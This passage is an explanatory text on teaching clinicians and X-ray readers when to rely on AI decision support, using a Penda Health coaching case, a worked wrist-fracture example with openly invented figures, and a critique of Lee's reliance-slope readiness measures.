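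Coaching is another way to continue the training. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya, told clinicians about the strengths and limitations of an AI that checked their decisions. Penda then tracked how often they acted on the advice and coached them individually. Many were surprised by how they compared with their colleagues. Through the coaching, Penda also found a problem unrelated to mental models. Some clinicians wrote up visits late, so the AI's advice could arrive after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

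Penda wanted clinicians to act on more of the most serious alerts, which it had reviewed and found to be generally good. Elsewhere, the same approach could teach people to accept bad advice. That would be less likely if the coach also went through cases where the AI was wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI checks wrist X-rays for fractures and has one known weak spot, wrists in plaster casts. The numbers are invented.

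| Images | Share of all images | AI correct | Readers correct alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| No cast | 80% | 95% | 90% |

Out of 100 images, the AI alone gets 88 right and readers alone get 89. A reader who accepts the AI's answer except on images with casts gets 93. Those images account for 8 of the AI's 12 errors, so this pattern is worth teaching.

Readers practice on 30 images. The AI is wrong on four of the ten that show casts and on one of the 20 that don't. Five of those 20 show metal plates, which the AI handles well, so that readers don't conclude that it fails whenever something covers the bone. The AI's first error comes within the first five images. On the job, a reader would have to read about 50 images to see four cast errors, and might wait weeks to learn the true diagnoses.

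**Feedback.** For each image, readers give their own answer and estimate the chance that the AI is right. They then see its answer, make a final decision and learn the true diagnosis. If the image shows a cast, they also read that the AI is right on 60% of such images and readers on 85%, so they should normally keep their own answer. At the end, they see the AI's results on images with and without casts. Because the AI was right on only 83% of the practice images, readers might underrate it, so they also learn that casts are rarer in normal work.

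**Test.** Readers go through the same steps on 60 new images, half with casts, but get no feedback. They give their estimates as percentages because the AI is right more often than not even on casts, so "yes" would be the best answer for every image if they were asked only whether the AI would be right. To calculate team accuracy, the designer weights the cast images at 20% and the others at 80%, to match their shares in normal work. The table shows what some typical readers would score.

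| Estimated AI accuracy, cast / no cast | Final decisions correct, cast / no cast | Team accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 95% | 85% / 95% | 93% | Knows the weak spot and acts on it |
| 60% / 95% | 60% / 95% | 88% | Knows it but accepts the AI anyway |
| 90% / 90% | 60% / 95% | 88% | Hasn't learned it |
| 60% / 60% | 85% / 90% | 89% | Distrusts the AI everywhere and ignores it |

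The two readers who score 88% need different help. The one who knows the AI's weak spot might benefit from a reminder beside each image that shows a cast, and the other needs more practice. The reader who distrusts the AI on every image needs to see more images without casts.

Thirty images of each kind are usually enough to tell 60% from 85%, but far too few to tell 90% from 95% for one reader. The designer has to look at the whole group to detect the smaller difference. To find out whether the rule itself helped, the designer should have a random half of the readers practise on the same images with the same feedback, but without ever seeing the rule.

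After an update, the designer tests the new version on saved images. If it now gets 90% of casts right, the old rule lowers accuracy, because readers who follow it get only 85% right.

### Judging readiness from records

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes using records of a team's work to judge whether it is ready. The records hold the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the truth. One measure is how often people accept the AI's wrong answers. Another is the reliance slope:

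reliance slope = agreement with the AI when it is right − agreement with the AI when it is wrong

Other measures track how long people take to reach a stable level of reliance, whether they keep it between sessions, and whether it carries over to a new version of the AI. Each measure has a suggested response. For example, if people accept too many wrong answers, the designer can have them practice on a set of collected failures. When the correct answers aren't known until later, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or watching for signs such as disagreements.

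Lee called this framework a starting point, didn't test it on a team, and left open the question of what makes a user ready. The wrist example shows why the measures need testing. Its figures assume that a reader's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| What the reader does | Agrees when the AI is right | Agrees when it is wrong | Reliance slope | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 89% | 13% | 76 points | 89% |
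| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 88% |
| Overrides only on casts | 98% | 43% | 55 points | 93% |

Lee treats a higher slope as a sign of better calibration, but here the reader who ignores the AI has the highest slope. Skilled readers agree with the AI mostly when it is right, even if they ignore it, because they are usually right themselves. The reader who follows the best simple rule also accepts the AI's few errors on images without casts, which lowers the slope. A designer who used only the slope would send the best reader back for more training. Lee's framework also includes team accuracy, and this example suggests giving it priority.

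### Where onboarding is a poor investment

Teaching people about error regions helps little when the AI's errors are scattered. If an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and its one teachable region covers about 11% of those errors, as with GPT-4o on school maths, even a perfect lesson could correct only about one decision in 100. The training time would probably be better spent checking the important answers.

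Frequent updates also reduce the value of a lesson. In the wrist example, the rule adds 5 correct decisions per 100 images for someone who would otherwise accept everything. If monthly updates keep moving the weak spot, a reader who sees 10 wrists a week gets about two more correct decisions from each round of training, while one who sees 100 gets about 20. The first reader may be better off with an on-screen reminder, which the developer updates with each version.

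Finally, some users can't do the task without the AI. A trainee who is right on 60% of X-rays with casts gains nothing by overriding an AI that is also right on 60%. Trainees like this need to learn to read X-rays first, preferably by checking their answers against true diagnoses so that they don't pick up the AI's mistakes. Until then, the lesson can be much shorter and teach them only to send every X-ray with a cast to an experienced reader. If the trainee accepts the AI's answer on everything else, the team still gets 93 of 100 images right.
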